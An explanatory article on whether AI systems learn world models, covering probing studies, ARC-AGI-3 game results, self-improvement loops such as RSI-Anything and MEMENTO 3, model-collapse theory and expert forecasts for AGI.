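This result supports LeCun's claim that a capable agent needs to be able to predict, but not his claim that developers must build the predictor separately. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it works equally well on an agent with a separate simulator and on a single network that goes straight from goals to actions. In the second case, the world model is information spread through the network. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan. They still see the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, because if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers may as well work on that problem directly.

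"General" here means able to pursue many goals in one environment. An agent that handles long programming tasks well should contain a good model of software but could still have a poor model of kitchens. The theorem is also conditional, so researchers have to test which environments today's language models have learned.

### Reading a board out of a network

The classic experiment used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT model, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or any information about the board. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The game has too many possible positions for the model to have memorized them.

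To find out whether a model trained on Othello moves kept track of the board, researchers used a probe, a second, much simpler model that predicts the position of each disc from the first model's internal activity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe, which does little more than add up weighted numbers, could do this. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

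These results are strong evidence that language models learn more from predicting tokens than which tokens go together. But they don't demonstrate a full world model, because a board position is only a state, *s*, and a world model must also represent how actions change it. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds.

### Right answers from the wrong map

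Predicting legal moves is a weaker test of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it has no information about the board.

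They therefore used two harder tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The second checks whether, when the sequences lead to different states, the model finds the continuations that tell those states apart. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes did extremely well by ordinary standards. Nearly all its turns were legal, and it found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys it had not seen in training. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in 91 per cent of cases. But the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on recognizing that two routes had reached the same place.

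This mattered as soon as the model faced detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns, the share of journeys it completed validly fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, the share fell to 8 per cent.

A model trained on random walks handled detours much better. It completed every journey when 10 per cent of turns were detours, and 74 per cent of journeys when 75 per cent were. It had trained on far more data, but that data also included what happens after a wrong turn, which perfect routes don't show. Even so, the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The true map with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors.

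In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999). This counts against the simplest version of LeCun's argument, because positions are continuous. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, which worked better than using the continuous numbers. But the orbits had no noise, and each planet had only two coordinates, so the test provides little evidence about video.

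The researchers then trained the same network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A different formula fitted the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions yielded Newton's law every time.

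The network resembled Johannes Kepler, who could describe the planets' paths without knowing about gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the network's inductive biases to explain why it did not learn the law of gravity. That fits an earlier result cited by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

The test itself may also have contributed to this result. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises the possibility that retraining a network to examine it corrupts the physics it had learned, and lists studies that found world models in unaltered networks. If so, the network might have represented gravity before the test. That knowledge would still be fragile, which matters because a system that keeps learning must retain what it knows when it meets a new task.

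All of these networks were small and specialized. Vafa and colleagues also tested three general models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the path of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The masses stay the same within one solar system, so anyone who guesses that Newton's law applies can calculate the rest from a single value. The models mostly did badly. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data, so they lacked the ability to recognize that it applied. Models have since become much better at that kind of problem.

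### Learning the rules by acting

ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is the best public test of whether language models can now discover how an unfamiliar world works. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the system's, squared. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that fails the level gets nothing.

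Frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarizes an analysis of 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The analysis found that the models often noticed what an action did locally but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also mistook new games for familiar ones and finished early levels without learning anything they could use later. The taxi model had much the same weaknesses.

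Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard set-up.

As with GPT-6 Astra in September, much of the difference between set-ups probably comes from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapted set-up with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard one, as many reports did. Sol did better when Rodionov ran it as a coding agent on the 25 public games, completing every level. Those games are easier than the ones ARC Prize keeps back and were public before Sol's release, but the result suggests that some of the rise since July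 comes from better use of an ability that models already had.

In the records of play, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra condensed each game into a kind of algebra, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When it could also run code, it built a world model in the strict sense, writing programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict where patrols would move, and another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

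Unlike the taxi model, such systems can also find rules that hold beyond the moves they learned from. The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reduced the 25 public games to 283 rules, with a median of ten per game. The final rules fitted every valid move in a new set of recordings, whereas an earlier, unsimplified version had fitted only 67 to 70 per cent of the moves on unfamiliar screens.

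An agent doesn't always need to write its model as a program. Rodionov compared agents that had to maintain a working simulation of the game with agents that only had to describe the game in words, though these could still run code. With GPT-5.5, the agents that used words did better than those with a basic simulation. Agents that also had to simplify their simulation and check it against everything they had seen did best, but used far more computing power. At its highest setting, Sol completed every public level from a description in words, with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline.

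*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) found something similar, and also that a more accurate model does not guarantee better play. With Claude Opus 4.8, repairing the simulation automatically after every mistake made it match past observations much more closely than letting the agent decide when to ask for a repair, but the score was lower (83.1 against 88.5). A simulation can reproduce the result of every move so far without revealing the goal of the game. In later tests with GPT-6.2 and the newest Claude models, every approach scored at least 98.7 on the public games, including the one with no explicit model, and the main benefit of the simulation was that the agent needed fewer actions.

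Nobody had shown these language models the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so they must have built their world models of the games during play. It therefore isn't quite right to say that they *contain* those world models. Their weights supply a general skill at building world models, and the model of a particular game exists only in the notes, the code or the temporary activity of the network. That skill may matter more for reaching AGI than any number of stored models, provided the system can keep what it builds.

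Not every language model has the skill. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, released in November, at 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where a system infers rules from fixed examples, but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Choosing which experiment to try next seems to be a separate difficulty from inferring rules. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a small Qwen model that, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "States the Rules but Skips the Test". The paper also cautions that completing a level doesn't prove the player understood the rule, because several explanations may fit the same success.

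### From grids to kitchens

Real situations rarely have one correct set of rules. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked five language models to write world models as programs. All five produced working programs for well-defined games. For open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 27 attempts, while the other three each succeeded in 16 or 17. But the two best models' programs differed on something as basic as whether chance played a part, which it did in 10 of the 11 worlds Claude wrote and only one of the 11 Sol wrote. The paper suggests that when all the models' programs differ for the same game, there are probably several reasonable ways to describe it. That is fair, but an agent will still do badly if it treats a risky situation as a certain one.

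ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, because its games are deterministic. A player who has seen what an action does in a given state knows what it will do there next time, whereas the same push can move a glass further on a wet table than on a dry one. The games also pause until the player moves, so a model can think for minutes before it acts, which it couldn't do if it had to catch a falling glass. Their grid of 4,096 cells holds about one-fiftieth as many numbers as the camera image that V-JEPA 2 starts from. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

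The results are therefore strong evidence against LeCun's broader statement that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, but much weaker evidence against his narrower argument about continuous, noisy data. Brockman's claim now looks right for worlds that a system can describe in symbols, which include most software, but unproven for robots. If AGI means outperforming people at work on a screen, the lack of a world model may no longer be the bottleneck.

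A language model could try to treat a kitchen like a game by writing a simulation and correcting it whenever a prediction fails. In ARC-AGI-3 the check is simple, because a correct program reproduces every cell of the grid. No program will reproduce every pixel of a wet table, so requiring an exact match would reject good simulations along with bad ones. A person or part of the system must decide which differences matter. For example, the simulation should include a puddle in front of a glass but can leave out the ceiling light reflected in it. LeCun's designs are meant to learn this distinction from video, while a language model gets very little practice at it from solving grid games.

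## Which has to come first?

Language models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar grid game, but they have not yet shown they can do the same in a kitchen. Automated researchers might close that gap once laboratories have handed enough of their work to AI. People might have to close it first if self-improvement can only strengthen abilities a system already has. Or self-improvement and world models might develop together, with progress in each making the other easier to improve.

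| What comes first | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI researchers can build good world models mainly with computers, existing recordings and simulations | AI research keeps accelerating for years, but prediction of the physical world improves no faster than before |
| World models | Self-improvement can't supply an ability that a system lacks | AI researchers that predict the physical world poorly design a system that predicts it well |
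| Neither, because they grow together | A better world model speeds up self-improvement, and the other way round | Improving both achieves no more than spending the same effort on one |

Investors are backing more than one of these views. Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants AI to improve itself, emerged in May 2026 with more than $650 million, according to 凤凰网. One of its founders, Yuandong Tian, used to work under LeCun at Meta. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion to build world models, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

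### Can automated researchers build world models?

Much research on world models already takes place entirely on computers. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from internet video, and H-JEPA's tests used simulations and recordings. An AI researcher could change how such a model trains, run the training, and measure how well the result predicts recordings it has not seen. This is much like improving a language model's Zulu, and it doesn't require a robot.

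At Davos, Hassabis gave reasons why this might not be enough. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he pointed to messy domains where answers are hard to check, and to robotics, where having "hardware in the loop" may limit how fast self-improving systems can work. He also left open how much of natural science could be solved through coding and mathematics.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a software experiment takes one hour, while a laboratory experiment takes two months because it tests whether a new robot fingertip survives constant use. AI plans both kinds instantly and runs them one after another, day and night. One experiment in a hundred succeeds, and each success makes the system 1 per cent better.

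| Over one year | One-hour software experiments | Two-month laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8,760 | 6 |
| Expected successes | about 88 | 0.06 |
| Likely result | 2.4 times as good | no change (94 per cent chance) |

Automation also speeds up software research far more than laboratory research. Suppose people needed eight hours to plan each experiment. A software experiment that runs for one hour would then take nine hours in all, so instant planning would make the research nine times as fast. Saving eight hours on a laboratory experiment that takes two months would speed it up by only about half a per cent.

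Buying more equipment solves only part of the problem. With 1,460 test rigs, the laboratory could run as many experiments a year as the computer. But it would still get results only six times a year, so the AI would have to choose most experiments before it knew how the others had turned out.

But the example exaggerates the difficulty for world models. A robot can try to pick up a cup in under a minute, and the result is clear at once. It takes months, however, to test wear, living cells, or how a household gets used to a robot. Hassabis's objection is therefore strong against a quick route to AGI by his own standard, which includes science and robotics, but weaker against the narrower claim that automated researchers could build a much better predictor.

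Purely digital research has another limit, which is the information in the recordings. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, discuss a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*, *B*)

*M* is how some part of the world works, *D* is the data, *B* is the system's background knowledge, and *Y* is what the system concludes from them. *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Computation can bring out information that is hard to find in the data, but it can't add any. If a film shows a hand lifting a glass but not how hard the fingers press, several accounts of the grip may fit the film equally well. Choosing between them then requires a measurement or an experiment.

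Few experiments may be necessary. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 could both learn mainly from plain video, with actions recorded for only a small part of it. If the same is true of touch and force, automated researchers could do most of the work on computers and use a modest number of robots for the rest. However, neither system learned from touch, so this is still speculative.

There is also a little evidence against putting self-improvement first. Genie 4's worlds seem to last no longer than Genie 3's did a year earlier, although AI was writing most of Google's new code by the time Genie 4 came out. But Google's general capability index had not accelerated either, so Genie may have had no extra research progress to benefit from. A fairer test would use a laboratory that works on physical prediction and has clearly sped up its research.

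### Does self-improvement only amplify existing abilities?

Arguments for building world models first often cite LeCun. A user-uploaded article on 凤凰网 attributes to him the view that recursive self-improvement only amplifies the abilities a model already has, so a language model that improves itself many times gets better at language but still lacks the abilities it lacked at the start. But the article does not quote him saying this, and it acknowledges that the H-JEPA paper never mentions self-improvement.

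LeCun's own remarks are about language models. In an April lecture, he said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). At a Paris conference in July, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

In November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, suggested that AI could soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* reports that LeCun was sceptical and pointed to physical tasks that children learn naturally but today's systems can't do.

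All of this supports the claim that language models lack something important, but a laboratory full of them might still be able to invent the missing part. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have built cameras that detect it. The amplifier argument works for a model that only improves the abilities it already has, and less well for one that designs a different kind of system.

凤凰网 also uses H-JEPA's results on robot recordings to argue against self-improvement. The model scored zero until the researchers made it infer which action had led from one state to the next, which stopped it from ignoring the arm. That fix came from people rather than from repeated training. This is true, but an automated researcher could have tried the same fix, and a score that rises from zero is easy to notice.

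The theory of how models learn from their own output gives firmer support to the idea of an amplifier. A few years ago, as AI-written text spread across the web, researchers worried that later models would train on it and deteriorate, which they called model collapse. A model trained on its predecessor's output can lose rare events and exaggerate the predecessor's mistakes.

Chance alone is enough to cause it. Suppose a model mentions some unusual accident in 1 per cent of its stories, and its successor trains on 100 of them. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 includes the accident. If the successor has no other data, it will never mention the accident, and nor will any model trained on its stories. Zenil and colleagues give the general rule for a simple model that copies the frequencies in its sample:

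expected diversity after a generation = (1 − 1/*N*) × diversity before it

*N* is the number of samples per generation, and diversity is the chance that two random samples differ. With 100 samples, about 13 per cent of the original diversity remains after 200 generations.

Model collapse is now mostly a warning about one bad procedure. Later research found that laboratories can avoid it by keeping earlier data, adding new data or correcting the output before they train on it. But avoiding decline isn't the same as improving. Zenil and colleagues first made this argument in January 2026 and have since narrowed it. They start with a model *Q* whose successor *R* trains only on *Q*'s output. The successor's average loss is

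*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*)

*H*(*Q*) is the unpredictability of *Q*'s output, which *R* can't change. *D* measures how much *R* differs from *Q*, and is zero only when they are identical. So even with unlimited samples, perfect training would only produce an exact copy of *Q*. Any other successor has a higher loss, even one that describes the world better.

Outside data changes this. In the simplest case, each new model is a mixture of the current model and the real distribution, with a share α from the real distribution, so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α.

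| Share of outside data in successive rounds | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0 |

In the last row, the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, but the corrections still add up to remove the whole error. Zenil and colleagues originally required the share to stay above some minimum, but they dropped that condition in the revised paper. A laboratory can therefore rely more and more on synthetic data without its models drifting from reality, provided the share of outside data doesn't shrink too quickly.

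The correction can also come from sources other than data. A program that plays Go against itself generates nearly all its own games, but the rules determine who wins. Running a program shows whether it works, and a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. An experiment can contradict the predictions of every model in the laboratory. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as outside signals, so their argument does not apply to the loops that laboratories mostly use for code and mathematics.

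The question of which comes first becomes more relevant when the tests also have to improve. The rules of Go always settle who won, but a laboratory that wants new abilities from its models needs new tests for them. If related models propose the changes, write the tests and grade the answers, the score may rise only because the models agree with one another. For example, if a planner and a grader both underestimated how far a glass slides on a wet table, the grader would approve the planner's mistake.

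So self-improvement doesn't have to wait for a physical world model, because AI researchers can make progress wherever there is an independent check on their work. For physical abilities, that check is the physical world, where Hassabis's point about hardware applies again.

Zenil and colleagues recommend an alternative to pure self-training that is also close to a world model. They want systems to construct explicit programs, equations or causal models, work out what these imply, and test the results. A neural network that does this would count as such a system. If systems worked this way, building and correcting world models would be part of how they improve themselves, so neither world models nor self-improvement would have to come first.

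### Improving the policy and the predictor together

Two papers from October 2026 try to build such a loop. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Anything*, combine a policy, which proposes actions, with a world model based on LeCun's JEPA approach, which predicts their results. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The policy proposes several actions, such as four ways to repair a program.
2. The world model predicts the result of each, and the system carries out the most promising one.
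3. The system compares the prediction with what happened.
4. The results can train the policy. They also train the world model if its predictions have become unreliable and there is enough data and budget.
5. Any new version has to pass a test on its own, and then the policy and world model have to pass one as a pair. If the pair fails, the system keeps the old pair.

Testing the policy and world model together catches a problem that separate tests would miss. If a robot learns to throw objects, a world model trained on pushing them may no longer be useful, even though the policy has improved. A new world model can also change which actions look best, and therefore which experience the policy learns from next.

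Cui and colleagues tried parts of this design on different tasks.

| Task | What the system updated | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing programs | The world model | 26.3% solved with a fixed verifier | 29.2% with a fixed world model, 31.2% with an updated one |
| Ticking the right boxes on a screen | Both | 51% at the start, 98% for a control system | 99% |
| Planning laboratory procedures | The policy, over five versions | 21.8% for the first version | 46.0% |
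| Finding good conditions for a chemical reaction | The record of measured yields | 82.2% yield with a standard search method | 96.2% after the same 40 experiments |

The results for program repair are the easiest to interpret, because the model writing the repairs stayed the same and every method ran about the same number of tests. Choosing repairs with a world model raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 5.5. Updating the world model added another 2.0 points, or 12 more successes in 600 attempts. This second gain could easily be chance, given how wide the interval was for the larger one.

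The screen task is the only task in the table where both parts changed, but it is too easy to be very informative, because the control system scored 98 per cent. On OSWorld, a harder test of using a computer, the success rate rose by 18.4 per cent of its starting value. A rival system that also improves several parts at once, but lacks a predictive world model of this kind, gained 12.3 per cent.

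In laboratory planning, the score more than doubled, but the successive gains shrank from 16.2 points to 4.0, 2.6 and then 1.5. The benchmark may get harder near the top, or the loop may be running out of easy improvements. The final 4-billion-parameter version slightly outscored a reference system that used a 35-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the benchmark compares written plans with established protocols, so it doesn't test whether the plans would work in a real laboratory.

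The chemistry result bears most directly on Hassabis's objection. A world model can help a laboratory choose which reactions to try, though it can't make a reaction finish sooner. In the two-month example, a system that predicted most of the failures might find a success among its six experiments, when it would otherwise probably find none. Cui and colleagues tested only two sets of reactions, both of the same well-known type, so the advantage may be smaller in less familiar chemistry.

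Cui and colleagues also describe a case in which automated research came first and produced the world model. An AI system searched for good ways to organize scientific agents, and the agents, organized the way it chose, built a model of how the immune system responds to treatments. Another agent then used that model to propose combining two treatments. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in an experiment, but the case is still evidence that AI research can create a world model where there was none, at least in a field with plenty of measurements.

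These experiments don't show the policy and the world model repeatedly improving each other. Cui and colleagues say that showing this would require evaluating both over many rounds of a single task. The evaluation would also have to include versions that use the same resources to improve only one of the two, to show whether improving them together is better.

### Learning the rules and using them

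*MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model, Claude Opus 5, unchanged and improves a rulebook in ordinary language and a program that implements the rules. The agent plans with the program, acts, and compares the result with the prediction. After a mistake, it decides whether the rule was wrong or only the code. It can use a new version only if the code reproduces every cell of every screen seen so far and the language model judges that the code follows the rulebook.

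The rulebook is useful because many programs can fit the same past observations. If every wall so far has been in column 7, then "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" are equally accurate, but their predictions differ as soon as a wall appears in another column. Writing the rule in words makes it easier to notice which assumption the code depends on.

The planner here works out its actions from the program, so there is no separately trained policy. But the rules still determine where the agent goes, and what it finds there changes the rules. An agent that wrongly believes a door is locked may never try the handle, and so never correct its mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried keeping two sets of rules that shared the same experience, and alternated between them to guide the agent. In the one game they tested, this cut the number of actions from 899 to 597.

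On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the ordinary version with one rulebook completed every level and scored 100.0, using 44 per cent as many actions as the human baseline. The same language model in ARC Prize's standard set-up scored 59.3 points lower. But the nearest rival system had already completed every level and scored 99.0, so the public games leave almost no room to show an advantage. The rulebook made learning more efficient but was not essential. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and kept the code, the agent still scored 100 on all three games they tried, but needed about 10 per cent more actions and 22 per cent more language-model turns.

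The agent also played the Atari game Pong, in which the ball keeps moving and there is an opponent to predict. It learned from about 9,500 frames, less than three minutes of play at normal speed, and then won all three test games 21–0. EfficientZero, an earlier system that learns its own world model, used 400,000 frames and scored slightly less. The comparison favors the new agent, because its language model was very probably trained on text about Pong, while EfficientZero started with no knowledge of the game. When the language model had to choose each move directly, it lost by 19 points, though in that test it had no memory beyond the last two observations.

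The program's version of Pong always had small errors in the drawing and in the movement of the paddles, so Zhao and colleagues also judged the program by whether the resulting player won. A kitchen robot would need a similar compromise, but kitchen work has no score to show which errors matter.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a route to recursive self-improvement. It is recursive because a better rulebook leads the agent to more useful evidence for the next revision. But people designed the revision procedure, and neither that procedure nor the language model changes. The agent carries rules from one level of a game to the next, which is a much smaller advance than getting better at learning new games.

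### From small loops to a frontier laboratory

A laboratory building its next leading model faces a harder version of the same problem. In RSI-Anything, the goal and the scoring stay fixed during a run, and a repair can be tried by running some tests. A laboratory has to decide what its next model should be good at, and the final test of its ideas is an expensive training run. If each run took two months, the laboratory could do only six a year, no more than in the robot fingertip example.

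Laboratories get around this by testing ideas on small models, so they need to predict which gains will carry over to large ones. A world model of training runs would help with these predictions, much as RSI-Anything's world model helped with chemistry. TasteVal found that the best models already have part of this ability, at least for small experiments. With better predictions, laboratories would waste less computing power, and the resulting stronger models might predict even better.

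Salvaggio notes that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but this does not show whether Claude is also getting better at predicting the results of full-scale training. A laboratory could find out by recording its models' predictions before each large run and comparing them with the results over several generations of models.

A laboratory can collect the data for this kind of world model as a by-product of its research, so the model and recursive self-improvement can develop together without anyone solving physical prediction first. But a world model for household robots needs data that computers alone can't produce. Automated researchers could design the model and choose the experiments, but robots would still have to carry them out.

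## When do experts expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they disagree about whether AI can do most of the remaining research on computers. If robots and laboratory experiments limit the speed of progress instead, AGI will come later.

### Forecasts by individuals

Dario Amodei has hardly changed his forecast. In January 2025, Kanchwala notes, he expected AI to outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. A year later at Davos, according to the World Economic Forum, he said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. Both statements point to 2027 or the very start of 2028.

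Demis Hassabis brought his AGI forecast forward considerably between January and October 2026. At Davos in January, he stood by an earlier forecast of a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, but later in the same session he said five to ten years. The two don't quite match, because the second range starts in January 2031 and so excludes the years to which the first forecast gives a 50 per cent chance. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) converts to 2028 or 2029. The near end of this range is more than two years earlier than that of the five-to-ten-year range, and the far end is more than six years earlier. Reports differ on the figures he gave in between.

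In November, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg. His earlier estimate was 50 per cent.

In October 2024, TechCrunch reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought human-level AI built on world models could take years, if not a decade. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the Turing Award with him, both gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023 (2028 to 2043). Hinton said he had little confidence in his range, while Bengio, writing in the *Journal of Democracy*, called his a 95 per cent interval. Both were forecasting AI that surpasses people, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Both ranges are now old, and Hinton said in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected.

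| Who and when | What they forecast | Date or probability | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, perhaps a little longer | AI that codes and does research speeds up work on its successors |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Five to ten years | Quick progress in coding and mathematics, slower progress in science, perhaps one or two missing ingredients |
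| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | Two to three years | Recent progress, with technical limits still to solve |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | A provisional update of his earlier 50% |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A score above 95 on the Hendrycks scale | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | A review of the gaps one at a time |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years, if not a decade | New designs built on world models |
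| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | AI that surpasses people | 5 to 20 years | Personal reassessments after the first powerful chatbots |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher, which is not AGI | March 2028 | Measurements of what agents do in its own research |

### Dates for self-improvement, but none for world models

The last row is OpenAI's goal rather than a prediction. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous goal, the research intern, on time. But it describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision, so even if it reaches the goal in March 2028, humans would still be part of the self-improvement loop.

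Other forecasts for recursive self-improvement are earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz himself wrote in November that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, much as Cotra's extrapolation does for superintelligence. He also listed reasons this could turn out wrong, such as mistaken estimates, bottlenecks or a decision to stop.

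Some company leaders say the process has already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Sam Altman in August as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines start to accelerate their own evolution. Elon Musk has said much the same as Altman since January. Axios adds that people still select research goals, check results and oversee the computers. Altman and Todd don't necessarily disagree, since Altman is describing the start of the process and Todd its near-completion.

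None of these forecasters has given a date for world models. At Davos, Hassabis said robotics might have its "breakout moment", but did not say when world models would be good enough. LeCun's forecast of a decade is for a whole human-level system, which would include a world model.

World models may lack forecast dates partly because, while a forecaster can ask when AI will do 90 per cent of a laboratory's research, there is less agreement on what a finished world model would do. Someone could choose a test, such as predicting the results of a robot's actions through half an hour of clearing up an unfamiliar kitchen, and ask forecasters when a model will pass it. Until somebody does, the claim that world models will delay AGI has no timetable. The closest thing to a timetable is Khoja and Hiscott's judgement that ordinary research and engineering would be enough.

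### Surveys and panels

Surveys of researchers give much later dates than company leaders do. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 people in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Such machines could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that small changes in wording can affect their answers more than their knowledge of AI does.

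The expert panel Lee cites, whose median was 2050, used a demanding definition that covers cost as well as ability. That may explain part of the gap between its date and Amodei's, but it can't explain why researchers' forecasts have also been far too late on narrow questions. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that settled one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

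A smaller study is more useful for the question of self-improvement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, whether AI progress would speed up threefold. This would mean that effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) grows as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

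| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

When asked to assume that AI could do month-long research (second row), the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, nearly reaching the experts' median, which hardly moved. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many expected that by 2027 anyway. They disagreed more about a third case, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. In that case, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

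The groups also disagreed widely about what would follow. Experts gave median probabilities above 18 per cent for each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 per cent. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

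The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, and METR calls them only suggestive. They also predate its finding that Anthropic is progressing at about 1.9 times its former rate. That finding doesn't settle the forecast, because it covers one company, uses a different scale, and compares against an earlier period that was already fairly fast. But eight per cent now looks low, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, and at least one laboratory is entering it at close to double its old speed.

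### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
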